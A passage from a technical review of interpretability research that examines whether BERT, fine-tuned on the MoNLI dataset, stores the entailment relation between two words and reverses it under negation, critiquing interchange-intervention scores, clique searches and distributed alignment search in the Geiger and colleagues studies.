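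The two scores can differ greatly. For example, 1,000 inputs could form 500 pairs, with every swap working except one of the two swaps within each pair. IIA would be 99.95%, but a clique could include only one member of each pair, so the largest would have 500 inputs. A clique also guarantees little about IIA. The 98 inputs from the 2020 study account for only 0.13% of all the swaps on MoNLI, and the remaining swaps could have succeeded or failed.

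IIA is also near chance for a location that holds the finished answer, at least on MoNLI. Swapping BERT's top CLS vector gives the output INFER predicts only when the base and source both contain "not" or both lack it, which is true of 50.5% of ordered pairs. A location with no effect scores 50%, as do random outputs, so a score near 50% is no evidence that a location holds the word relation.

On other tasks, the floor is higher. Geiger and colleagues illustrate IIA with a network that computes AND, the operation that is true only when both of its inputs are true. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false. The two hidden neurons are

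H1 = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and H2 = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and the network answers "true" when H1 + H2 is greater than 1. It gets all four possible inputs right. The high-level model copies x₁ into a variable V1 and x₂ into V2, then combines them with AND. Pairing V1 with H1 and V2 with H2 gives 16 swaps for each variable, and 26 of the 32 succeed. IIA is 81.25%.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithm predicts "true" after only 8 of the 32 swaps, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75%. This network gets only 2 of those 8 right. It succeeds on half of the 8 swaps that should change the output. It fails on the others because each neuron also contains a trace of the other input, which the network needs to push the sum above 1. Papers that report IIA should also give the score for a location where swaps have no effect, and preferably the success rate on swaps that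 should change the output.

### When a variable doesn't line up with neurons

The early searches were *localist*, meaning they paired each variable with a set of whole neurons. Networks may not be organised this way. In the 1980s, researchers such as David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Paul Smolensky argued that one neuron can help represent many concepts, and that one concept can be a pattern across many neurons. A *distributed* alignment allows for this by pairing a variable with directions in the space of possible states, and those directions may involve all the neurons at once.

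The difference matters once two variables share a vector and the researcher has to separate them. It didn't matter in the 2020 and 2021 studies because they swapped whole vectors, which moves everything in a vector together.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* has a small example, again with a network that computes AND. Its hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees:

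H1 = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°
H2 = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The output is H1 + H2 − 1.8, and the network answers "true" if this is above 0. It gets all four inputs right. As before, V1 is the first input and V2 the second.

If the base is [0, 1] and the source is [1, 1], setting V1 to its source value makes both variables true, so the algorithm predicts "true".

| Run | H1 | H2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
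| Base [0, 1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 (false) |
| Source [1, 1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 (true) |
| Base with H1 from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 (false) |
| Base with the first rotated dimension from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 (true) |

Swapping H1 fails because the first input also affects H2, which keeps its old value. The fix starts by rotating the pair (H1, H2) back by 20 degrees, so that the two new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. The first coordinate is then replaced with the source's, and the pair is rotated forward again. This changes both neurons, and the network outputs "true".

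Here, the rotated swap reproduces the source's entire hidden state, because the two inputs differ only in x₁. The source [1, 0] is a better check because copying its whole state gives −0.52 (false), while swapping only the first rotated dimension still gives 0.08 (true), as the algorithm predicts.

The whole-neuron alignment fails on 2 of the 32 single-variable swaps, for an IIA of about 94%, while the rotated alignment scores 100%. The network exactly copies its inputs and then combines them, but in coordinates that don't line up with the neurons. A researcher who looked only at neurons might reasonably conclude that it does so only approximately.

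### Learning the rotation

In that example, the designers of the network knew the angle. For a trained network, distributed alignment search (DAS) has to learn the rotation, adjusting it in small steps to reduce an error. Suppose h is the network's state on the base and h′ its state on the source. DAS applies a rotation R to both and builds a new state:

h_new = R⁻¹(the base's coordinates from Rh, with the variable's coordinates taken from Rh′)

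The network continues from h_new to an output. DAS compares this with the output the high-level model predicts for the same swap and adjusts R to reduce the difference, repeating this over thousands of swaps. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed, so training changes only R, and with it how the state is described. DAS can handle several variables at once by giving each its own set of coordinates and its own source.

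Researchers still have to choose a layer, a token, and the number of coordinates for each variable. In the BERT experiments, they used only the CLS vector, because a rotation covering every token would have been too large. The 2020 study had placed the word relation at the position of the changed word in the hypothesis, so the two studies used different token positions.

DAS also carries a risk that trying out fixed locations did not, which is that the rotation may simply fit the training examples instead of capturing a variable. A rotation of BERT's 768-number vector has 294,528 adjustable angles, and the training sets held between 10,000 and 24,000 swaps. Some of the angles don't matter, because turning a variable's coordinates among themselves changes nothing, but many others do. The researchers set aside test swaps, but the scores in their main tables are the best of three runs, measured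 on the training swaps. Test scores would be a safer guide to whether the rotation had captured a variable.

### The cost of trying every group

If a variable can occupy any 16 of 32 neurons, there are about 600 million groups to try. For the brute-force comparison, the 2023 researchers tried only groups of neighbouring neurons. They slid a window along the layer one neuron at a time for the equality task, but tried only five starting positions for BERT's CLS vector. They timed each search on a single layer and estimated how long the full set of groups would have taken.

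| Task | Groups tried | Time for those groups | Estimated time for all groups | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 32 | 31 seconds | 6 × 10^8 seconds (19 years) | 502 seconds |
| Word entailment in BERT | 5 | 198 seconds | 2 × 10^58 seconds | 1,105 seconds |

So DAS took longer than the search the researchers actually ran, about 16 times as long on equality and 6 times as long on BERT. It is faster than an exhaustive search, which nobody could run on BERT.

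The windows are also a poor substitute for that exhaustive search. The numbering of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so neurons 1 to 16 are no more likely to encode a variable together than any other 16. On the equality task, the best window reached an IIA of 0.60 for the model with both equalities, while DAS reached 1.00, but much of that gap could come from testing so few groups of neurons.

In a second comparison, the researchers converted the rotation that DAS had learned into the nearest whole-neuron alignment. They paired the coordinate and neuron that shared the largest entry in the rotation matrix, removed both from consideration, and repeated this until every coordinate had a neuron. On equality, this alignment scored 0.73. There was evidently a better group of neurons than any of the windows, although even this one was far from perfect.

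The comparison with brute force is unusable for BERT because all nine printed brute-force scores are identical to those for the equality task, almost certainly because of a copying error. The nearest whole-neuron alignments for BERT scored between 0.47 and 0.51, no better than a location with no effect. This suggests that the directions DAS found were spread widely over the vector, but it doesn't rule out a good group of neurons.

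### Are single neurons interpretable after all?

In late 2026, several researchers challenged the view that neurons are the wrong place to look. In an informal October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that the field had misread its standard examples of neurons with unrelated functions. The most famous was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both.

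Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts, a co-author of the early Stanford studies, thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier.

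More systematic evidence followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, traced what causes neurons in another Qwen model to fire and how later neurons use their output. Most had a single function, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some did have several. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has the same effect on unrelated inputs, promoting the word "John" both when the question is who wrote a certain Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords.

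These results don't justify the localist search of BERT's vectors, because "neuron" means something different in them. Tigges and colleagues use the word for a hidden unit inside a layer's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. The localist baseline for BERT instead grouped the 768 coordinates of the vector above a token. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each hidden unit has a fixed vector w, and when its activation is a, it adds a × w to the running vector above the token. Changing the activation from a to a′ therefore shifts that vector by (a′ − a) × w, which generally alters many coordinates at once, so a swap that is localist among hidden units is distributed among the coordinates.

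If researchers could tell what each hidden unit does, they could start a brute-force search with units whose function resembles the variable they want, then test those units by swapping their values. They would still have to find the right group of units. Shone and Dunlap report that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, even though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. If BERT spreads a word relation over its hidden units in the same way, a search that swaps them one at a time would miss it, even if each unit's function were clear.

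## Does BERT store the entailment relation between two words and reverse it under negation?

Geiger and colleagues (2020) looked for INFER's word relation in a BERT network that they had fine-tuned on sentences containing "not". They concluded that the network "at least partially embeds a theory of lexical entailment and negation". This conclusion combines the claim that BERT computes which of two words is more general with the claim that it reverses the relation when the sentences contain "not". There is fairly good evidence that BERT stores some information about the words in one place, at least for a small group of inputs, but weaker evidence that it then reverses the relation.

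### Building the dataset

To make a pair for MoNLI, the researchers took a random sentence from SNLI's training data and picked a noun in it. They looked up the noun in WordNet, a database that links English words to more general and more specific ones, and tried those words in its place. A replacement had to occur in SNLI's training data, and the new sentence had to be grammatical and make sense. They did this by hand, discarding unnatural-sounding sentences and correcting mistakes in the originals.

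For example, WordNet lists "flowers" under "plants", so "The three children are not holding plants" becomes "The three children are not holding flowers". The first sentence entails the second, since children who aren't holding plants aren't holding flowers either. In the opposite order the label is neutral, because children who aren't holding flowers might still be holding ferns. Every replacement gives two pairs, one labeled entailment and one labeled neutral. Without "not", the flowers sentence entails the plants sentence, and the opposite order is neutral.

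MoNLI has 1,202 sentence pairs in which "not" applies to the changed word and 1,476 in which it doesn't. Some of the words are further apart in WordNet than "plants" and "flowers". In one pair from the Hugging Face copy of MoNLI, a diver has seen no fish and therefore no pike, and "fish" and "pike" are five steps apart. The largest gap in the dataset is seven steps.

The algorithm INFER labels all these pairs correctly because it applies the same rule that was used to construct them. It stores the relation between the two words in a variable named *lexrel*, which is "forward" if the premise has the more specific word (pug, then dog) and "reverse" if it has the more general one (tree, then elm). An output of "forward" means entailment, and "reverse" means neutral. INFER looks up the relation between "pug" and "dog" and doesn't specify how to find it. BERT could therefore obtain the relation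 by any means and still count as running INFER, as long as it stored the relation and then used it as INFER does.

### BERT's answers before and after fine-tuning

Geiger and colleagues compared BERT with three older designs. CBOW combines the vectors of a sentence's words, ignoring their order, BiLSTM reads each sentence in both directions, and ESIM matches the words of one sentence with those of the other. They trained all four on SNLI alone, then fine-tuned them on MoNLI pairs containing "not". The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

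| Network | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" | SNLI after fine-tuning | New words with "not" after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 | 65.9 | 95.5 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 | 74.6 | 93.5 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 96.2 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.5 | 90.0 |

Before fine-tuning, BERT got 94.4% of the pairs without "not" right but only 2.2% of the pairs with it, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A network that got 94.4% of word relations right and ignored "not" would score 5.6% on the negated pairs, so BERT answered roughly as if "not" weren't there.

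SNLI gives a network little training in reversing the entailment relation under negation, since only 38 of its examples have a negation in both sentences. But adding MNLI, a broader inference dataset with about 18,000 such examples, barely changed the results. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the correct labels for those examples may not depend on reversing a word relation.

Other researchers had found the same weakness. *Can Neural Networks Understand Monotonicity Reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) tested leading inference networks on a wider range of monotonicity problems. The networks scored under 55%, and did especially badly when the correct inference ran from general to specific. *Probing Natural Language Inference Models Through Semantic Fragments* (Richardson and colleagues, 2020) found that a BERT-based network could master its monotonicity tests after a few minutes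 of fine-tuning, without losing its scores on the standard ones.

Fine-tuning on MoNLI had the same effect on BERT, raising its accuracy from 2.2% on negated pairs to 90.0% on negated pairs with new words. BERT lost only 0.3 points on SNLI. ESIM scored higher on the new words (96.2%) but lost 31 points on SNLI. The researchers tried different amounts of fine-tuning data and kept the version of each network with the best average on the two test sets. Selecting by test score probably makes all the results look slightly better than they should.

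### Why the test used new words

If the researchers had split the negated pairs at random into training and test sets, the same two words could have appeared in different sentences in both sets. A network could then have memorised that "tree" followed by "elm" in a sentence with "not" means entailment, and labelled the test sentence correctly without representing that "tree" is more general than "elm".

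To prevent this, the researchers changed different words in the training pairs than in the test pairs. *Modular Representation Underlies Systematic Generalization in Neural Natural Language Inference Models* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, lists these words by topic. The 1,002 training pairs involve words such as "person", "instrument", "food" and "tree". The 200 test pairs involve "dog", "building", "ball", "car", "mammal" and "animal". The networks had seen all these words in SNLI, and BERT had evidently learned how they were related, but none of the networks had seen the test words under "not" in the fine-tuning data. To pass, a network has to apply what it learned from pairs like "tree" and "elm" to pairs like "dog" and "pug".

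This rules out memorised word pairs, but it doesn't show that the network uses "not", because every fine-tuning pair and every test pair contains it. A network could label every pair correctly by answering "entailment" whenever the premise has the more general word, whether or not "not" is present. CBOW scored 95.5%, so the task evidently requires little information about sentence structure.

The SNLI scores are some evidence that BERT did not begin to reverse the relation everywhere. SNLI contains many pairs, like the one about dogs in a field and animals outdoors, where the inference runs from specific to general. A network that reversed the relation everywhere should start to get such pairs wrong, as ESIM may have done. Yanaka and colleagues had found that networks trained on one direction of inference tend to get worse at the other, so BERT's steady score is an achievement.

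BERT may still have relied on a different cue. The two sentences in a MoNLI pair differ by one word, while those in an SNLI pair usually differ by many. A network that reversed the relation whenever two sentences were almost identical would do well on SNLI and on negated MoNLI pairs, but would fail on the MoNLI pairs without "not". Running the fine-tuned BERT on those 1,476 pairs would test this, but the paper reports no score for them.

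Geiger and colleagues also varied what the networks were trained on before the negated pairs. BERT scored 96.7% on the new words without SNLI training, and ESIM scored 98.0% when it started from GloVe, a set of ready-made word vectors. With no pretraining, BERT fell to 62.3% and ESIM to 35.5%. The networks' information about words therefore came mostly from general text, not from inference examples. BERT's 62.3% also suggests that the data contain a few regularities that help a network predict labels without using the words' meanings.

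The researchers call this behavioural evidence weak because a network can pass such a test without any particular internal structure. They chose to examine BERT more closely because it was the only network that learned the new task without losing its ability to do the old one.

### Probes found the relation almost everywhere

The researchers then trained probes on the 36 candidate locations above the two changed words and CLS. Each probe was a linear classifier with four hidden units. One set of probes predicted lexrel and another predicted INFER's final output. For comparison, they also trained probes on random labels.

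The probes for lexrel did well everywhere except in rows 1 and 2 above CLS, and those for the final output did well everywhere except in rows 1 to 4 of that column. In rows 3 and 4 above CLS, then, the probes could recover the relation but not yet the answer. Geiger and colleagues point out that this fits INFER, which must compute the relation before it can produce an answer.

But the other two columns don't fit that order, because probes could read the final answer from row 1, after a single layer. If the information probes can read showed what BERT had already computed, BERT would have solved the problem in the first of its 12 layers.

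A simpler explanation is that many words predict the relation on their own. "Person" and "instrument" are usually the more general word of their pair, so a probe that recognises "person" in the premise can predict "reverse" without using the other word. The comparison with random labels doesn't rule this out, because the researchers assigned those labels input by input. Two sentences with "person" in the same place could have different random labels, so recognising the word wouldn't help predict them. The researchers also trained and scored the probes on the same data, all of MoNLI, so the scores don't show whether a probe would work on new words.

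In any case, the probes couldn't identify a location that BERT used.

### Putting a dog in the place of an elm

One example in the paper shows how a swap can do better. The base, written out in full, is "This is not a tree" followed by "This is not an elm". Its lexrel is "reverse" because "tree" is more general than "elm", but with "not" in both sentences, the first entails the second. The source is "A pug runs" followed by "A dog runs". Its lexrel is "forward", and since there is no "not", the first sentence entails the second here too.

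In a row-3 swap, the source's vector above "dog" replaces the base's vector above "elm", and the remaining nine layers compute a label. Every other vector in row 3, including the one above "not", still comes from the base's sentences about trees and elms.

If the replaced vector holds lexrel, the base now has the value "forward". BERT should reverse this because of "not" and answer "neutral".

The pug example is a good test because both inputs have the label "entailment" but the predicted result is "neutral". If the swapped vector had no effect, or only made BERT copy the source's answer, BERT would still answer "entailment". Not every swap rules out these alternatives. The table shows what BERT should answer for the same base with three different sources.

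| Source | Source's own label | If the vector holds lexrel | If it holds the final answer | If it has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pug runs / A dog runs | entailment | neutral | entailment | entailment |
| A dog runs / A pug runs | neutral | entailment | neutral | entailment |
| This is not a pug / This is not a dog | neutral | neutral | neutral | entailment |

With the last source, which also contains "not", the word relation and the final answer lead to the same prediction.

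### Four groups of inputs

The researchers chose row 3 above the changed word in the hypothesis, which is a plausible place for the relation. By row 3, BERT has had three layers in which to add information about "tree" to the vector above "elm", and it has nine more in which to take "not" into account.

There they found four cliques that don't overlap, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 inputs, all too large to come from random outputs.

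The largest clique covers 3.7% of MoNLI, and all four together cover 9.1%. The combined figure is generous because swaps between different cliques may fail. At least one swap between the two largest did fail, since otherwise they would have formed a single clique of 161 examples.

The 98 inputs in this clique are also concentrated on a few topics. They contain only 13 of MoNLI's 69 distinct "hyponyms", while random samples of 98 inputs consistently contained more than 30. (A hyponym is the more specific word of a pair, but the paper's list includes "person", "food" and "instrument", so these are probably the general words.) Geiger and colleagues take the low count as a sign that the clique reflects "a coherent semantic space" and didn't arise by luck.

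That seems right, but it also counts against the idea of a general theory. Once INFER has the relation between two words, it no longer uses the words themselves, so "forward" from a pair about dogs should work just as well in a sentence about musical instruments. If swaps mostly succeed among words on related topics, the vector may hold something more specific to those topics than "forward" or "reverse". In the earlier version of the paper, Geiger and colleagues admit that it is hard to say what this concentration reveals about BERT's representations.

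The number of input pairs that test whether a swap changes the label depends on how the clique's inputs divide between the two relations. The paper's text doesn't give these totals. An even division would give 2,401 such pairs, and the minimum is 97. The researchers report only that "many pairs" in each clique had an effect on the output.

The text also does not give the number of inputs with and without "not", and only a clique that mixes them can distinguish the word relation from the final answer. If all 98 inputs had "not", the clique would also be compatible with a BERT that reverses every relation in MoNLI regardless of "not", because it would behave exactly like INFER on the negated pairs.

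### How much does "partially" claim?

The earlier version made a bolder claim. Its title presents "modular representation" as underlying BERT's success, and its text describes the cliques as "conclusive evidence" that BERT creates such representations for several large sets of examples. The published title is *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*.

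The test also changed. The earlier version compares BERT's label after a vector is swapped with its label when the words are replaced instead, so that "This is not a tree / This is not an elm" becomes "This is not a pug / This is not a dog". A swap succeeds if the two labels are the same. The published test compares the swaps with INFER, so the two tests match only when BERT labels the edited sentences as INFER would.

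Yet both versions report cliques of exactly 98, 63, 47 and 37. The BERT under study scores differently on the new words, with 94.5% in the earlier version and 90.0% in the published one. So it's unclear which test the clique sizes come from, or whether both versions studied the same network. The choice of test may matter little in practice, because a network that labels nearly all MoNLI pairs correctly would usually give the same result on both.

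By the published definition, BERT implements INFER over any set of inputs on which every swap succeeds. Such a set can be very small. For example, two inputs with opposite relations qualify if two swaps succeed, which would happen a quarter of the time with random outputs. The claim that BERT implements INFER over some set is therefore very weak unless the set is large and varied.

Geiger and colleagues argue that the true set may have more than 98 members because their search was limited. They tested only one location in full, used the same location for every input, swapped whole vectors (a limit that DAS later removed), and relied on a greedy algorithm.

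BERT could also store the relation in several vectors at once. Swapping the vector above "elm" leaves the vector above "tree" unchanged, and later layers can still use it. If BERT compares the two words more than once, replacing a single vector would often not change the label, even in a network that follows INFER closely.

For all these reasons, the test could have missed an algorithm that was there, so 98 is a poor estimate of how much of the MoNLI dataset BERT handles the way INFER does. But they aren't evidence that the real figure is higher, because BERT could have produced the same four cliques while handling most of the dataset by some other method.

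MIT's *Modular Computation* (2020), a set of seminar slides, draws a stronger conclusion, that BERT very probably implements INFER at some level, though it also asks why the cliques weren't bigger. This conclusion rests on the figure of 10⁻⁸, which rules out only random outputs, not other mechanisms that would also produce large cliques.

*Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021) cites the swaps as evidence that inference networks represent word relations "quite well" and use them to predict labels. It doesn't mention that the finding was restricted to small subsets. It also applies the finding to networks that fail under negation, although the BERT in the experiment had already learned to handle negated pairs through fine-tuning.

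Geiger and colleagues ran every swap at row 3, so they could have settled some of this by reporting what fraction of the label-changing swaps succeeded across all of MoNLI. They could also have tested the reversal directly by reporting that fraction separately for swaps between a sentence with "not" and one without it.

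## Is the stored item a relation, or just the two words?

INFER looks up the relation between "pug" and "dog", stores it as "forward", and doesn't use the words again. A network could instead keep both words and compare them later. Copying "pug" and "dog" into another input would then change the label in the same way as copying "forward", so a successful swap doesn't show whether the network stored the relation or the two words. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports an attempt to distinguish the two.

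### Separating the relation from "not"

The 2023 researchers fine-tuned a new BERT on MoNLI until it labelled every pair correctly, including held-out ones. They then used DAS to look in the CLS vector for two variables at once, the word relation and the presence of "not". Some swaps replaced one variable, and others replaced both, taking each value from a different source input.

For example, suppose the base is the entailment from "This is not a tree" to "This is not an elm". Taking the relation from "A pug runs / A dog runs" should change the label to neutral, as before. Taking only the absence of "not" from that source should also give neutral, because nothing then reverses the base's relation. Taking both should give entailment again.

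The table shows the IIA for three high-level models. Each range covers searches that gave a variable 64, 128 or 256 of the vector's 768 coordinates.

| High-level model | Row 7 | Row 9 | Row 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word relation and "not" | 0.65–0.67 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Word relation only | 0.88–0.91 | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Identity of one word | 0.88–0.89 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.88–0.93 |

The model with both variables reached 1.00 at row 9, with 256 coordinates for each variable. This fills a gap in the 2020 evidence, because a location that held only the finished answer could not score so high. This BERT therefore seems to keep "not" separate from the words at row 9 and combine them later.

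These scores again come from the best of three runs on the training swaps, though an appendix also plots accuracy on unseen ones.

### Splitting the relation in two

The researchers then asked whether the coordinates that seemed to hold the relation could be divided into parts that hold the words. With 256 coordinates, the test works as follows:

1. Learn the rotation that gives the relation its own 256 coordinates, then freeze it.
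2. Learn a second rotation that acts only on those 256 coordinates, and assign half of them to one word.
3. Replace those 128 coordinates with the source's, leaving everything else as it was in the base.
4. Check whether BERT gives the label that the base would have if that one word had changed.

For example, the base could be "A man is talking to someone in a car" followed by "A man is talking to someone in a taxi". The label is neutral, because the car may not be a taxi. If the source supplies "vehicle", BERT should compare "car" with "vehicle" and output entailment. The researchers always chose a new word that was more general or more specific than the base's premise word, since a pair such as "car" and "tree" has no clear label.

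The scores at row 9 were 0.97, 0.97 and 0.98. The researchers concluded that BERT's apparent representation of entailment is a "data structure" containing two word identities. The equality network scored about 0.5 on the same test, no better than chance.

If they are right, the vector at row 9 holds what BERT needs to work out the relation, but not the relation itself. BERT could still follow INFER in the last three layers by comparing the words and then reversing the result. But the perfect score for the relation at row 9 would not show that BERT had computed the relation by then.

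The test covers only one word, so the evidence for two word identities is less complete than this conclusion suggests. The main text says it is the premise word, while the appendix says it is the hypothesis word. The researchers infer what the other half of the coordinates holds, but they don't report swapping it separately.

The replacement words can also make a copied relation look like a copied word. Suppose the 256 coordinates hold only the relation, and the second rotation puts it in the half assigned to the word. If the source is "A motorcycle stopped / A vehicle stopped", the swap copies "forward" into the base about the car and the taxi, and BERT predicts entailment. Entailment is also the correct answer for "car" and "vehicle", so the test counts this as a successful swap of the word.

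The two predictions agree whenever the new word is more general than both premise words, or more specific than both. They differ only for words in the middle of a hierarchy, such as "dog", which is more general than "pug" but more specific than "animal". Suppose the base is "A pug runs / A mammal runs" and the source is "An animal sleeps / A dog sleeps". Copying the relation would make the label neutral, but copying "dog" would leave it as entailment, since a pug is a dog.

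The appendix doesn't report how many of the swaps were like this, but they are probably rare in MoNLI. Of the 200 negated test pairs in the 2020 study, 88 are listed under "dog", and only 4 each under "mammal" and "animal". A genuine relation could therefore have scored well on the splitting test too. In the equality task, the objects are random vectors, and you can't tell much about which objects they are from whether they match, so some of the difference between the two tasks may come from the data.

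The scores also depend on how well the search goes. DAS found one word with an IIA of 0.93 when it could use the whole vector, and 0.98 when it could use only the 256 coordinates assigned to the relation, using 128 coordinates both times. The unrestricted search could have chosen any direction available to the restricted one, so it must have missed a better alignment. Differences of a few points in these results are therefore weak evidence about BERT.

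### Could a single word explain the 2020 swaps?

The 2023 result can't establish what the 2020 BERT stored, because the two studies tested different locations in networks that were trained differently. The 2020 swaps were at row 3, above the changed word in the hypothesis, whereas the 2023 splitting test was at row 9, above CLS. The 2020 BERT was trained on SNLI and then on negated MoNLI pairs, and was tested on new words. The 2023 BERT was trained on MNLI and then on 10,000 examples that the paper describes as a random sample of MoNLI. As MoNLI has only 2,678 pairs, the sample must include repeats or newly made sentences. The paper doesn't mention keeping the test words out of training, so this BERT could have memorised many of the word pairs, which would make a general relation less necessary.

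Still, the splitting test suggests another explanation for the 2020 swaps. The vector above "elm" at row 3 is only three layers away from the input, and it may mainly carry the word "elm". Swapping in the vector above "dog" would then make BERT compare "tree", which is still in the premise, with "dog". Neither study makes this argument about the 2020 swaps. It is an inference, but the two possibilities predict different results for some pairs of inputs:

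| Base | Source | If the vector holds the relation | If it holds the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is not a tree / This is not an elm | A pug runs / A dog runs | neutral | neutral |
| A pug runs / A mammal runs | An animal sleeps / A dog sleeps | neutral | entailment |
| A pug runs / A dog runs | An elm fell / A tree fell | entailment | not entailment |
| This is not a tree / This is not an elm | An elm fell / A tree fell | neutral | entailment |

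Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with the example in the first row, but it can't show whether the vector holds the relation or only the word. "This is not a tree" doesn't entail "This is not a dog", so the label should be neutral either way. If the vector holds only the word, the two sentences in the last row become identical, so the label stays entailment.

A vector that holds only the word could even produce a large clique. Suppose every input lacks "not" and pairs "person" with a more specific word:

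- If "person" replaces "man" in "A person sings / A man sings", the sentences become identical and the label changes to entailment. INFER predicts the same change for a source such as "A woman sings / A person sings".
- If "man" replaces "person" in "A woman sings / A person sings", the label changes from entailment to neutral (provided BERT doesn't answer "contradiction"). INFER again predicts this, for a source such as "A person sings / A man sings".
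- If both inputs have "person" in the same sentence, the label stays the same, as INFER predicts.

All these inputs would form one clique with many swaps that change the output. But if the base contains "not", the first two swaps leave the label unchanged, while INFER predicts a change. This is another reason the number of inputs with "not" in the 98-input clique matters.

That clique is concentrated on a few topics, which fits this explanation. But it seems to cover 13 general words, and a vector that held only the word should fail on many swaps between unrelated topics, as in the third row of the table. So either the 13 words are closely related, as "person", "adult" and "woman" are, or the vector holds something more general than the word.

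The vector might encode how general the word is. "Tree" is usually the more general word in a pair, whatever the other word is, so swapping in its vector could signal "forward" even in a sentence about pugs. The results would match INFER's on most of MoNLI, with or without "not", even though BERT never compared the two words.

Word frequency could provide a rough version of this signal. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that in WordNet pairs, the more general words have an average frequency of 12.18, compared with 4.13 for the more specific ones. A network could use this difference to guess the direction of entailment without knowing how the words are related.

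Swaps with middle words, as in the second row of the table, are the best way to distinguish these possibilities. "Dog" is usually the general word in MoNLI, so both a stored word and a stored level of generality would probably give entailment, whereas a stored relation would give neutral. Another useful test would be to edit only the hypothesis word, run BERT on "This is not a tree / This is not a dog", and compare the label with the result of the swap. The earlier version of the 2020 paper made a similar comparison but replaced both words.

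### Do other inference networks represent the relation?

Julia Rozanova's group at the University of Manchester has tested related networks in several ways. In *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) built the NLI-XY dataset by putting word pairs, including those from MoNLI, into new sentence contexts. No word pair or context appeared in both the training and test sets. They trained linear probes on the final vectors above the two words to predict the relation between them and whether the context was upward or downward monotone.

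Their control suited the problem better than the 2020 study's did. They gave each word pair one random label and kept it wherever the pair appeared, so a probe that could memorise word pairs would also do well on the control. For a BERT trained on SNLI, the chosen probe predicted the relation with only 51% accuracy. There were three possible relations, including "unrelated", and always guessing the most common would have scored about 40%.

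RoBERTa-large, a bigger model of the same type, scored much higher after training on MNLI, at 84%. But the probe received the vectors for both words, so it could have estimated how general each word was and compared the estimates itself. So even a high score on new words doesn't show that the network had stored the relation.

Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, tested the networks' answers instead. They replaced both words in a sentence pair and kept the context fixed. Some replacements kept the relation the same, as when "There are no students yet / There are no first-year students yet" became "There are no people yet / There are no women yet". Others changed both the relation and the correct label. A network that used only the relation and the context would change its answer for the second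 kind of replacement but never for the first.

| Network | Answers changed, same relation | Answers changed, different relation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on SNLI | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on MNLI | 34.3% | 61.3% |
| RoBERTa-large, also trained on HELP | 27.6% | 75.4% |

BERT changed its answer about equally often whether or not the relation changed, so its answers evidently depended on the particular words. But this BERT had not been fine-tuned on MoNLI and got only about 49% of NLI-XY right, so it may have little in common with a BERT that does the task well. RoBERTa-large was much more sensitive to the relation, but even after training on HELP, a set of monotonicity problems, it changed its answer in more than a quarter of the cases where it shouldn't have.

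In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues also intervened on the networks' internal states. They used probes to find directions in the top CLS vector that carried the word relation or the monotonicity of the context, then removed them. Removing either set barely changed the answers of the RoBERTa network trained on HELP, which got 79.8% of NLI-XY right. Removing the directions that predicted the correct label also had little effect, lowering accuracy by only 1.6 points. The vector must have carried information about the label in other directions too. The small effect of removing the relation directions therefore isn't evidence that the network ignored the relation.

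They then did the opposite and kept only the directions the probes had found. Accuracy rose almost as steeply with directions for the word relation as with directions for the label itself, but with directions for monotonicity it didn't rise much faster than with random ones. This suggests that the word-relation directions are useful to the classifier, but the probes could also have picked up information that only correlates with the relation. A network that follows INFER has already applied the reversal by the top row, so that row is a poor place to look for the relation and the monotonicity as separate variables.

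Newer language models seem to represent some word relations better. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained probes to sort WordNet pairs into five categories, with no word shared between training and test pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes on the best layer were 75% accurate for pairs where the second word was more general and 84% accurate where it was more specific, compared with 56% and 64% in GPT-2. They also changed selected features of the models' states, but measured the effect on the probe and not on the models' output, so they don't claim that the models use these features to predict words.

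### Is "not" a separate step?

INFER compares "tree" with "elm" first, then reverses the relation. A network could instead build representations of "not a tree" and "not an elm" and compare those directly. It would give the same labels without storing the relation between "tree" and "elm".

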